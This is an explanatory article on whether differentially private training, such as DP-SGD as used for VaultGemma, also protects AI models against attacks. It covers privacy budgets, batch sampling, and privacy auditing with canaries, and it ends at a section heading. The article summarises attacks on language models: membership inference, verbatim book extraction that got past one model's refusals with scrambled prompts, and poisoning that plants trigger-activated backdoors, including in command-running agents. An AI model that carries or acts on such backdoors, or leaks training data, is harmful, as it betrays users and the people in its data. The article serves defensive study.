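# Can differentially private training coexist with strong security for AI models?

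## What differential privacy promises and what model security requires

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding, removing or changing one unit of an algorithm's input data, such as one person's record, barely changes the probability of any output. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for databases of personal information, where an analyst needs totals and averages but should not learn about any one person. It also applies to machine learning, because training is an algorithm that takes a dataset and produces a model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called weights. The weights can reveal a good deal about the data. Training with DP provably limits this leakage, usually with some loss of utility, meaning how well the model does its job.

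Model security includes confidentiality, which means that the model does not reveal its training records, and integrity, which means that nobody without authority can change what it does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists violations of both in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as "privacy compromise" and "integrity violation", along with attacks that make a system slow or unavailable. DP was designed to protect confidentiality, and whether it helps or harms integrity depends on the attack.

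### Four attacks

Membership inference attacks try to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can reveal private information. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part amounts to knowing the diagnosis. The simplest attack works because training lowers a model's error on its training examples. The attacker measures the error on the target record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. With language models, the signal is higher confidence on text from the training set, though *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that this signal is hard to isolate when the training set is huge and the text outside it is similar.

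Extraction goes further and makes the model output its training data. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried this on four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue verbatim, and if that worked they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, with no trick to get around its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers had submitted 258 scrambled variants of the instruction to get past its refusals. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter. The two high figures are extreme cases, since most attempts on other books recovered a tenth of the text or less, but they show that a model's weights can hold most of a book.

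Poisoning works in the opposite direction. The attacker tampers with training data to change the model, often to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that each combined a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. At every model size 100 documents were too few but 250 were enough, which for the largest model was 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is relatively harmless, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for an agent that runs commands on the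 user's machine, and the resulting backdoor survived later training on clean data.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters slightly at the time of use, without changing the training data, so that the model gets it wrong. The standard case is a stop sign with small changes that a vision system classifies as a speed limit sign.

### The definition

Let M be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, so that running it twice on the same data can give two different models. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

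$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

In words, the chance that training on D gives a result in S is at most e^ε times the chance that training on D′ does, plus δ. Suppose D contains a patient's record and D′ does not, and let S be all the models that correctly complete the sentence "Her diagnosis is" for that patient. Training without the record could still produce such a model, by luck or from general medical patterns. Including the record can raise the chance of getting such a model to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small δ. The same holds with D and D′ swapped, so the record cannot make any result much less likely either.

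The two numbers ε and δ are the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The multiplier in the guarantee grows exponentially with ε, from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to 2.7 at ε = 1 and roughly 22,000 at ε = 10. If we ignore δ, a result with a 1% chance without the record has at most a 2.7% chance with it at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the bound for that result is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. It still limits very unlikely results: a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing somebody's nine-digit number by luck would have at most a 22-in-a-million chance after training on it. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, puts the usual ε for simple statistics below 1 and notes that deep learning commonly relaxes it to anything up to 10. Setting ε and δ to 0 would give perfect privacy, but the model would be useless because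 its output would be independent of the data.

The δ term allows for a small probability that the multiplier does not hold. In the worst case, an algorithm could have probability δ, for each record, of emitting something that only that record could have caused. With n records, it would expose δn of them on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. The noise-adding methods that developers use in practice fail more gradually, because when the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger one does.

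Definitions of "neighbouring" datasets differ in how a record may change. Some add or remove a record, and others replace it with an arbitrary different one, as *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) does. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so for the same ε the replacement definition gives a roughly twice as strong guarantee. Anyone comparing two published values of ε first has to check which definition each one uses.

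The other detail is the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. It can be one training example, one document, or everything that one user contributed. If someone mentions an illness in two hundred messages and the unit is a single message, the guarantee covers each message separately but leaves open what they reveal together. Choosing a unit is difficult for text because information about a person also appears in documents that other people wrote. The Harry Potter case has the same difficulty. A book that famous very likely appears in a web-scale dataset in many copies and long quotations, but a guarantee for one document limits only the effect of one copy.

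Unusually among privacy methods, DP gives a guarantee that nobody can weaken by working on the output afterwards. This property is called post-processing. Suppose an attacker applies some procedure f to the finished model, such as a membership test or a long series of prompts. The models for which f gives a particular answer form a set S, so the probability of that answer is the probability that the model is in S, and the inequality already covers every S. The limit therefore holds against attackers with unlimited computing power or outside knowledge about the person, and against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It stops holding only if someone goes back to the private data, for example to train on it again, which adds further privacy loss to the total.

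Integrity has no such property. Someone who obtains a privately trained model and edits its weights can make it do anything, and the privacy guarantee will still hold for the edited model.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Ponomareva and colleagues list the points where an adversary might access a machine learning system, from the raw data through the intermediate steps of training to the finished weights and the predictions. DP matters most for the weights and the predictions, which developers often have to expose. At earlier points, the main defence is ordinary access control. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST draft by Near and Darais (2023), states that DP alone does not protect data during collection, storage and analysis, and that a breach that leaks the raw records nullifies any guarantee from training. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) have since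 replaced the draft with a final version.

DP also does not prevent model theft because, as NIST notes, it protects the training data and not the model. An attacker can still copy the weights, or build a working imitation by training on the model's answers to many queries. But DP's guarantee holds under post-processing, so a thief who has the weights of a privately trained model can learn no more about any single training record than the guarantee permits.

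A differential privacy guarantee about the training set does not cover data that reaches the model after training, such as what users type, the files they attach and the records a chatbot looks up to answer them. A hospital could fine-tune an assistant on patient notes with a very small ε and still leak today's conversations through a badly secured log. The guarantee also does not cover prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, or instructions that an attacker hides in a web page for the model to read.

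By design, DP does not protect facts about groups. Near and Darais say it promises an outcome that is "about the same whether or not you contribute your data", so harms that would have happened anyway do not violate that promise. If a model learns from medical records that smokers tend to get lung cancer, an insurer can use that against a smoker whose record was never in the data. Attackers may also want to know what share of the training set has some sensitive attribute. According to NIST, several teams have tried DP as a defence against this and reported negative results.

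### Why privacy might bring integrity with it

None of these gaps affects poisoning, where differential privacy offers protection it wasn't designed to provide. In the same inequality, let D be a clean dataset, D′ the same dataset plus one record that an attacker wrote, and S the set of models that behave as the attacker wants. If clean training has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing such a model by accident, then at ε = 1 one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 10,000, plus δ. This limit holds for every possible record, including the most damaging one, regardless of who wrote it or why.

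DP-SGD, the standard way of training with DP, limits how much any one example can influence the model and then adds random noise. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, therefore credits DP training with some resistance to poisoning when the attacker changes only a few samples.

The differential privacy (DP) guarantee is for one record and weakens as more records change, a property known as group privacy, but poisoners seldom stop at one record. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, and one person can put that many pages on the web. A larger unit of privacy would help if all the pages carried the same author's name, since the guarantee could then treat them as a single contribution, but the open web has no reliable record of who wrote what. More encouragingly, success in the same experiments depended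 on the absolute number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. A DP guarantee also depends on the number of records rather than their share, so a bigger dataset does not automatically put the attacker beyond its range. The models in these experiments were trained without DP, so 250 is not an estimate of how many documents it would take to poison a privately trained one.

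The argument does not apply to adversarial examples, because the attacker changes the input at the time of use and leaves the training data unchanged, so there is no D′ to compare. A model can satisfy the definition with a tiny ε and still misread an altered stop sign.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether private training and strong security can coexist combines three separate questions, and a yes to one does not answer the others.

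Does training a model with DP, without any other defence, also make poisoning or adversarial examples less effective? Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) call such side effects unintended interactions in *AMULET*, a software library for testing them. These interactions can be harmful as well as helpful. For example, adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on adversarial examples, can make the model more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

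A developer who wants one model to be both private and secure might combine DP with a separate security defence. Waheed and colleagues treat this separately from side effects, because two defences that each work alone can weaken each other or ruin the model's accuracy when combined. For example, a filter that deletes suspicious training records is itself a computation on private data, so the privacy proof has to cover the filter too. Noise that hides individuals also blurs the patterns that a robust model needs to learn.

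Whether one system can enforce both privacy and security is partly a question of who can see what during training. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data in readable form, and each sends updates to a central server. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of those updates. This helps protect users' privacy, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that the server can then no longer screen individual updates for malicious ones. They describe a similar problem with differential privacy, where attackers can manipulate their data or updates before the private aggregation step, which then hides the manipulation. Both problems arise because someone has to inspect the contributions but nobody is allowed to read them, and they have little to do with the mathematics of the trained model. One proposed solution is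 to inspect the contributions inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read and whose code outsiders can check.

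## How private training limits what a model reveals about one record

A neural network learns in small steps, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss) and computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight giving the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Whatever the model learns from a record reaches the weights through that record's gradients.

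DP-SGD, the differentially private version of stochastic gradient descent, limits each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its standard form. DP-SGD works step by step because the program can directly cap each example's influence on a single step. Nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can shift a deep network's weights over a whole training run, so the simpler method of training normally and adding noise to the finished weights would need enough noise to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model.

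### The algorithm

Suppose the dataset has N examples and the developer wants batches of about L. The developer also chooses a clipping length C and a noise multiplier σ. One step of DP-SGD then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, including each example independently with probability q = L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than C, shrink it to length C.
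4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by L and move the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.
6. Update the running total of privacy loss.

The noisy average that moves the weights is therefore

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

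Clipping each example's gradient guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. Without clipping, an unusual example could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Ordinary training often uses clipping too, for stability, but usually clips the batch's average gradient. That wouldn't protect individual examples, because one very large gradient could still set the direction of the update. The sum is divided by the expected batch size L because the actual size depends on which examples are in the batch.

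The noise obscures the small influence a record still has after clipping. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested clipping with and without noise. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before a planted value and checked whether it produced the value. With clipping but no noise, one of their four models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, produced almost none of the values that appeared 10 times, 38.7% of those that appeared 20 times and all of those that appeared 50 times. Another, Gemma-3-1B, produced more of the values repeated 50 times with clipping alone (83.3%) than with no protection (61.7%). With noise added to reach ε = 5, the attack recovered none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts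 across the four models.

Each noisy training step still leaks a little about the record, and privacy accounting adds up these leaks. For a given outcome, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability with the record to its probability without it. Some draws of noise make the record look present and others make it look absent, so the losses partly cancel over many steps. In the usual range of settings, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long only doubles it.

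Earlier theorems used this cancellation for noise of any kind. The "moments accountant" of Abadi and colleagues also uses the exact shape of the Gaussian distribution, which allows a tighter proof. For the same run of 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 and the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. Today's accountants compute the distribution of the privacy loss numerically and are close to exact. A developer who adds noise without doing this calculation may well have a private model but cannot say how private it is.

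### The numbers for VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained with DP throughout pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the full configuration. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training ran for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences. These settings give ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

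The noise on the sum of gradients has a standard deviation of 0.614C per coordinate. After division by the batch size, the noise on the average is

$$\frac{0.614\,C}{517{,}989} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-6}\, C,$$

or about 1.2 millionths of the clipping length. That sounds like nothing, but each of the billion weights gets its own draw. Taken together, the draws form a vector of length about 0.04C (multiply by the square root of a billion). The average gradient can be at most C long and is normally a good deal shorter, since different examples pull in different directions, so noise of this size is a nuisance but still lets the model learn.

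With batches a hundred times smaller and the same σ, the noise vector would be nearly 4C long, far longer than any average gradient could be. Smaller batches would permit a slightly lower σ, because each sequence would take part less often, but nowhere near a hundred times lower. This is why the batches contain half a million sequences. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), accordingly recommends a much smaller model and a much larger batch than one would choose without DP.

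The noise looks surprisingly weak compared with what a single sequence can contribute. A sequence can add at most C to the sum, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.614C. If an attacker could see one step's noisy sum, and knew that a particular sequence was either in that step's batch or missing from the dataset, the noise alone would not hide very well which was true.

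Most of the remaining protection comes from choosing batches at random, an effect called privacy amplification by subsampling. VaultGemma's dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences. If training used all of them, each sequence had about a 1-in-25,000 chance of entering any given batch and took part in about four of the 100,000 steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

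A δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is one in about 9 billion, which is roughly 1/n for this dataset. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n, so this value is less strict than it looks. The practical effect is probably slight, because Gaussian noise fails gradually.

### When the batches are not random

Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and works through it in blocks of equal size, which is faster for data too big to hold in memory. Many developers of private models have also shuffled their data but computed ε as if each batch were an independent random draw. This practice goes back to Abadi and colleagues, who wrote that they shuffled "for efficiency" and assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis".

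Random sampling and shuffling can give very different privacy guarantees. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared them for a single pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Random sampling gives ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives at least 10.99. Processing the data in a fixed, known order gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level. This happens because a shuffled record appears in exactly one batch per pass. An attacker who knows the other records can rule out batches that seem to contain only those and narrow down where the target must be. Random sampling draws each batch independently, so a record's absence from one batch gives no information about whether it is in the others.

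These are worst-case calculations, but audits have also found excess leakage. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) ran training many times with and without a target record and measured how reliably an attacker could tell the runs apart. With the settings of published models and the strongest attacker, the leakage was up to four times the stated ε. With a weaker attacker, it depended on the batch size. For a small image classifier with a stated ε of 1, the audit measured an ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100 but found no violation with batches of 1,000. The leakage was worse with a method some programs use, which forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. With that method, the audit measured an ε of at least 1.0 when the stated value was 0.1.

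Developers no longer have much reason to accept this. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) showed how to sample randomly from very large datasets, and models trained this way were about as good as those trained with shuffling at the same σ. Random batches vary in size, which is awkward for AI chips designed for fixed shapes, so the method sets a maximum batch size, fills small batches with blank examples and drops the surplus from large ones. VaultGemma's developers started with ordinary uniform batches and then switched to this method.

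When the surplus is dropped from a full batch, removing one record from the dataset lets another take its place, so the sum changes by up to two clipped gradients instead of one. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) gives a proof that counts this doubling only when a batch overflows. The earlier approach was to make overflow so unlikely that its probability could be included in δ. VaultGemma is an example of how much spare capacity this requires. Its hardware processed 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences per update, some 6,300 more than the expected batch. The batch size had a standard deviation of only about 720, so an overflow at any point in the run was extremely unlikely, and blanks took up less than 2% of the batch.

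All of these proofs assume that nobody outside learns how many examples each batch contained. That is easy to arrange in a data centre, but a server that collects updates from phones can count the messages. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, propose adding a random number of blank messages to hide the count. In their calculations, this raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the normal variation in batch size.

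### From ε to a limit on attackers

The definition of DP converts directly into a limit on membership inference. An attacker looks at a finished model and answers "member" or "not a member" for some target record. Let S be the set of models for which the answer is "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of S is the attack's true positive rate, the share of members it catches. If the record was not there, the probability of S is the false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly accuses. Substituting these into the definition gives

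$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped and for the answer "not a member", which puts a second limit on the attack. The share of members it misses must be at least e^(−ε) times the share of non-members it labels correctly, minus a small term for δ. The table combines both limits and ignores δ.

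| ε | Most members an attack can catch at 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |

For VaultGemma, at ε = 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of members. A correct flag can still be useful to an attacker. If an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and flags 74 and 10 of them respectively, a flagged record has an 88% chance of being a member. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, which is closer to most real situations, that chance falls to about 7%.

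At ε = 8, the bound permits an almost perfect attack at a 1% false positive rate, and it only starts to limit attacks substantially at false positive rates below about 1 in 3,000. Yet ε = 8 is a common choice in deep learning, and models trained at that level are usually much better protected than the table implies, because a single pair (ε, δ) is a crude summary of what the noise does.

A trade-off curve describes a privacy guarantee more fully than a single (ε, δ) pair. It gives the lowest possible rate of missed members for every false positive rate. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) introduced this form of guarantee, called f-DP, where f is the curve. One simple family of curves has a single parameter, μ, and describes how well an attacker can guess whether a number was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP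 for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, computed the trade-off curve for an image classifier with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a 10% false positive rate, the curve limits an attack to catching at most 61% of members, while the pair alone would allow more than 99.9%.

They also show that comparing values of ε can mislead when δ differs. For example, Gaussian noise that gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than noise that gives ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so they recommend that developers publish μ. The bell-curve description fits well when the noise multiplier is 2 or more and training runs for at least 400 steps. VaultGemma falls outside this range because its multiplier is 0.614.

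However, the bell-curve model applies exactly to training in a fixed order, so it shows how much random sampling strengthens VaultGemma's guarantee. Four passes over the data in an order the attacker knows, with the same noise, would give μ ≈ 3.3. An attacker who saw all the updates could then identify up to 82% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with the 7.4% that the actual guarantee allows.

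According to Gomez and colleagues, the curves that limit membership inference also limit how often an attacker can reconstruct a record or infer a hidden attribute. If an attacker would succeed 1% of the time without seeing the model, the curve's value at a 1% false positive rate is the highest success rate the attacker can reach after seeing it.

Private training also needs a minimum amount of noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that for one shuffled pass with M updates, a noise multiplier below 1/√(2 ln M) always allows a strong attack. For 10,000 updates the threshold is about 0.23, and below it some attacker can get both the false-positive and false-negative rates down to 27% or less. Splitting training into more steps helps little, because the threshold is still 0.19 for a million updates. The same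 result holds for random sampling, up to a constant factor.

Ertan and van Dijk stress that this limit comes from the standard analysis's assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update, and is not inherent to the algorithm. Someone who downloads a finished model sees only the final weights. *Scalable DP-SGD* cites a proof that, even against such a person, no better guarantee is possible in general, because for some loss functions the final weights reveal as much as the whole sequence of updates. A better guarantee would need extra assumptions about the model, which are hard to justify for deep networks.

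### One sequence is not one person

VaultGemma's guarantee limits the influence of one 1,024-token sequence, which may not correspond to any real-world unit, such as a document. The developers packed several short documents into one sequence and split long documents across several to fill the sequences efficiently. A short email may therefore be in the same sequence as two unrelated web pages, while a novel spans a hundred sequences or more, and the guarantee applies to each sequence separately.

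Repetition weakens the guarantee further. To give its better sources more weight, Google sampled their documents more than once, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. *VaultGemma* states that repeated sequences count as separate units. The simplest form of group privacy multiplies ε by the number of copies. Two copies at ε = 2 give ε = 4, which raises the limit on an attacker's true positive rate, at 1% false positives, from 7.4% to 55%. With three copies, ε is 6 and the limit is close to 100%. This calculation is crude and the true leakage may well be lower, but by this measure the guarantee gives almost no protection to a sequence that appears seven times.

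Sinha and McKenna describe the guarantee informally. If a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. Such widely repeated facts include both the capital of France and the home address of someone whose details appear on dozens of websites, and the algorithm cannot tell these apart. The claim about single sequences slightly overstates the protection at ε = 2, which allows the model to become up to 7.4 times more likely to give a particular answer. In practice, this matters only for facts the model already had some chance of guessing.

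They add that where each piece of data clearly belongs to a user, protecting everything from one user would be better. DP-SGD can do this with little change, by computing one combined contribution per person and clipping that, but protecting data by user is rarely possible with web text.

The VaultGemma guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. The model reuses the tokenizer from earlier Gemma models, and Google built that tokenizer without DP. However, its list of 256,000 common text fragments is unlikely to expose anybody.

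In tests, private training can protect data well beyond the unit its formal guarantee covers. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, that unit was one training example, so for a phone number that appeared 50 times, ε = 5 became 250, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee, yet the attack recovered nothing. Google likewise detected no memorised text in VaultGemma, despite the repeated documents. The two findings suggest that the noise protects more than can be proved, but a different attack might recover more, and no theorem would usefully limit how much.

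### Noisy votes and correlated noise

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is an alternative to DP-SGD that also gives a DP guarantee. It leaves the training algorithm unchanged and adds noise to predictions. The developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains an ordinary model, a "teacher", on each one. The teachers then vote on the labels of new, non-private examples. The developer adds noise to the vote counts and gives each example the label with the highest noisy count. The developer then trains a "student" model on these labeled examples and releases only the student.

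The proof rests on what *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) calls the critical observation that a private record can affect at most one teacher, and so can change at most one vote. If 180 of 250 teachers label a scan "benign" and 70 "malignant", neither one changed vote nor, in most cases, moderate noise will change the outcome. If the split is 125 to 125, a single record could decide the label. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), which introduced PATE, added the noise to protect records in such ties.

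The student is necessary because the teachers have no protection. Each one may have memorised parts of its data, and *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) warns that anyone who could inspect their weights might recover it. Every noisy vote also uses some of the privacy budget, so the developer asks for only a fixed number of labels. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) made the budget last longer by answering only when the teachers largely agree, because those answers use the least of it and are also the most likely to be correct.

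PATE works with any kind of model, but it needs non-private examples to label and enough private data to divide among the teachers. Adding teachers reduces the influence of each vote but leaves each teacher less data to learn from. PATE suits tasks with few possible labels, such as sorting scans. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every position, and making each choice by noisy vote would quickly use up the privacy budget.

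DP-FTRL (FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader") stays closer to DP-SGD but correlates the noise across steps, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. This helps because the final weights depend on the sum of all updates, and the noise in that sum harms the model. Over 100 steps in which each record takes part once, independent noise adds up to 10 times the noise of a single step. If each step also subtracts 90% of the noise drawn at the previous step, an attacker can combine successive updates to remove some of the noise, so each draw has to be about 2.3 times larger to give the same guarantee. The total is still only about 3.2 times the single-step noise of the independent method.

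The method is attractive in practice because the proof does not need random batches. Feldman and colleagues note that methods without sampling arose in federated learning, where a server cannot control when a phone is available and can see how many phones reply. Recent versions can combine correlated noise with some random sampling. In *DP-λCGD* (2026), each record goes into randomly chosen batches, and a parameter λ sets the strength of the correlation. With this sampling, smaller values of λ worked better than those that would minimise the error in the summed noise, so the benefits of correlated noise and random sampling partly overlap.

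### Public pretraining, deduplication and redaction

A much more common way to reduce the accuracy lost to privacy is to start with a model already pretrained on public data without DP, and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the private data. The model then has less to learn from noisy gradients. In results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce, an image classifier trained from scratch at ε = 1 was 56.8% accurate on a standard test, and one that started from public pretraining reached 94.7%.

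VaultGemma's developers object that private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. The original model may already have memorised personal information from the web, and fine-tuning it privately does not erase that information. If the weights are public, anyone can spend as long as they like searching them for it. Calling the result "private" creates a false sense of security, because the word applies only to the fine-tuning data. A hospital that fine-tunes on patient notes could fairly reply that it is responsible for those notes and not for the web data. But this does not help a person whose details were in the web data, and calling that data "public" often means only that a crawler could reach the page.

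Private pretraining protects only the pretraining data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, the model revealed 45.8% of the values that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. A developer who wants to protect both datasets has to use DP in both phases, and a record that appears in both datasets incurs the privacy loss from each phase.

Many developers rely on cleaning the data instead. There is good evidence that deduplication, which removes repeated text, helps, since models reproduce repeated passages far more often than unique ones. In one of Noor and colleagues' tests, on Gemma-2-2B without DP, none of 50 planted values were extracted when each appeared once, but 90% were when each appeared ten times. However, deduplication sets no upper limit on what the model can learn from the remaining copy. It also removes repeated text, not repeated facts, so a phone number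 in ten differently worded messages would still appear ten times.

Redaction removes names, numbers and other personal details before training. Google lists it in VaultGemma's model card as an addition to DP, and says automated tools filtered out "certain personal information and other sensitive data". A filter protects only what it detects, so it may catch a telephone number but miss a paragraph that describes someone's illness, job and village closely enough to identify them. DP-SGD limits the influence of that paragraph without having to detect that it is sensitive.

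Data cleaning and DP complement each other because each protects text that the other misses. DP-SGD is strongest for text that occurs once and weakens with every copy, so deduplication helps by removing copies. Redaction can delete a widely repeated address that DP would allow the model to learn. VaultGemma combined DP with filtering, but it gave good sources more weight by deliberately repeating some documents, which worked against deduplication.

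## What attackers recover from privately trained models

The proofs in the previous section set an upper limit on leakage, but they do not show how close a real attack comes to it. They also hold only if the training program meets their assumptions exactly. Researchers investigate both issues by attacking models, a practice called privacy auditing.

### How an audit works

The auditor writes a distinctive record, called a canary, and trains the model many times, tossing a coin before each run to decide whether to include it. An attack then examines each finished model and guesses whether the canary was in the data. The previous section converted ε into a limit on such guesses, and an audit does the same calculation backwards. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives the conversion as

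$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{true positive rate} - \delta}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

Suppose the attack detects the canary in 40% of the models trained on it and wrongly reports it in 2% of the others. Then ε is at least ln(40/2), or about 3, so a developer's claim that ε = 1 would be false. A matching formula uses how often the attack reports the canary absent, and the auditor reports the larger of the two bounds.

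The two rates are estimated from a limited number of runs, so the auditor has to allow for chance. Auditors usually do this by putting the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate into the formula. Proving a high lower bound therefore takes many runs. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), who began this line of work with *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, calculated that with 500 runs with the canary and 500 without it, an auditor can never prove more than ε ≥ 4.54 at 99% confidence, even if the attack is right every time.

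Jagielski and colleagues used poisoned records as canaries, chosen for their effect on the model. Ordinary backdoor records were almost useless because they rely on large gradients, which clipping removes. On a standard set of clothing images, they gave a lower bound of at most 0.11 for training with clipping and no noise, where the true ε is infinite. The researchers instead chose records that push the model in a direction where it varies little between training runs, so that even a small push is detectable. Their lower bounds came within about a factor of ten of the proved ε. They compare auditing to cryptanalysis, in which ciphers are tested by attacking them. A successful attack is conclusive, but a failed one adds only some confidence, because it's "hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks".

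Later audits closed most of the remaining gap. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), auditors can now get within about 30% of the proved ε under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. They first did this with "gradient canaries", records whose gradients the auditor sets directly. Someone who only contributes data cannot do that, but the result still matters to developers because a tighter proof will not lower ε much against an attacker who can.

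When an audit's lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, either the program has a bug or the proof assumed something false. Annamalai and colleagues found the extra leakage from shuffled batches this way, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) applies the method to DP libraries.

### Audits with one training run or none

Training a large language model a thousand times is too expensive, so a one-run audit plants many canaries in a single run, tosses a coin for each, and counts how many tosses the attack guesses correctly. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets more information from each run by proving that a canary's score approximately follows a bell curve.

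An audit that uses one training run still gives much weaker evidence than one that uses hundreds. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), one-run audits of an image classifier trained at ε = 10 gave lower bounds on ε of only about 0.7 to 1.0 with specially designed canaries, and the results varied by about 0.4 from run to run. At ε = 1, every type of canary gave a bound close to zero. A low bound from a one-run audit may therefore reflect either strong privacy or a weak audit.

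All these methods need the developer's cooperation. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative for outsiders. The auditor takes a finished model, some records that were certainly in its training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and some that certainly were not, such as text written after training ended. But old and new texts differ anyway. If the training records are books from before 2020 and the others are books from after 2023, an attack can separate them by vocabulary and topic alone. A naive audit would then report leakage even from a model whose outputs did not depend on its training data.

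Cebere and colleagues borrow a remedy from medical researchers, who face the same problem when they compare patients who chose a treatment with patients who did not. The team estimates from each example alone how likely it is to be a member of the training set, and discounts the attack's guesses accordingly. The corrected audits still found measurable leakage on an image classifier and on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The method loses power when members and non-members have too little in common.

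### VaultGemma's memorisation test

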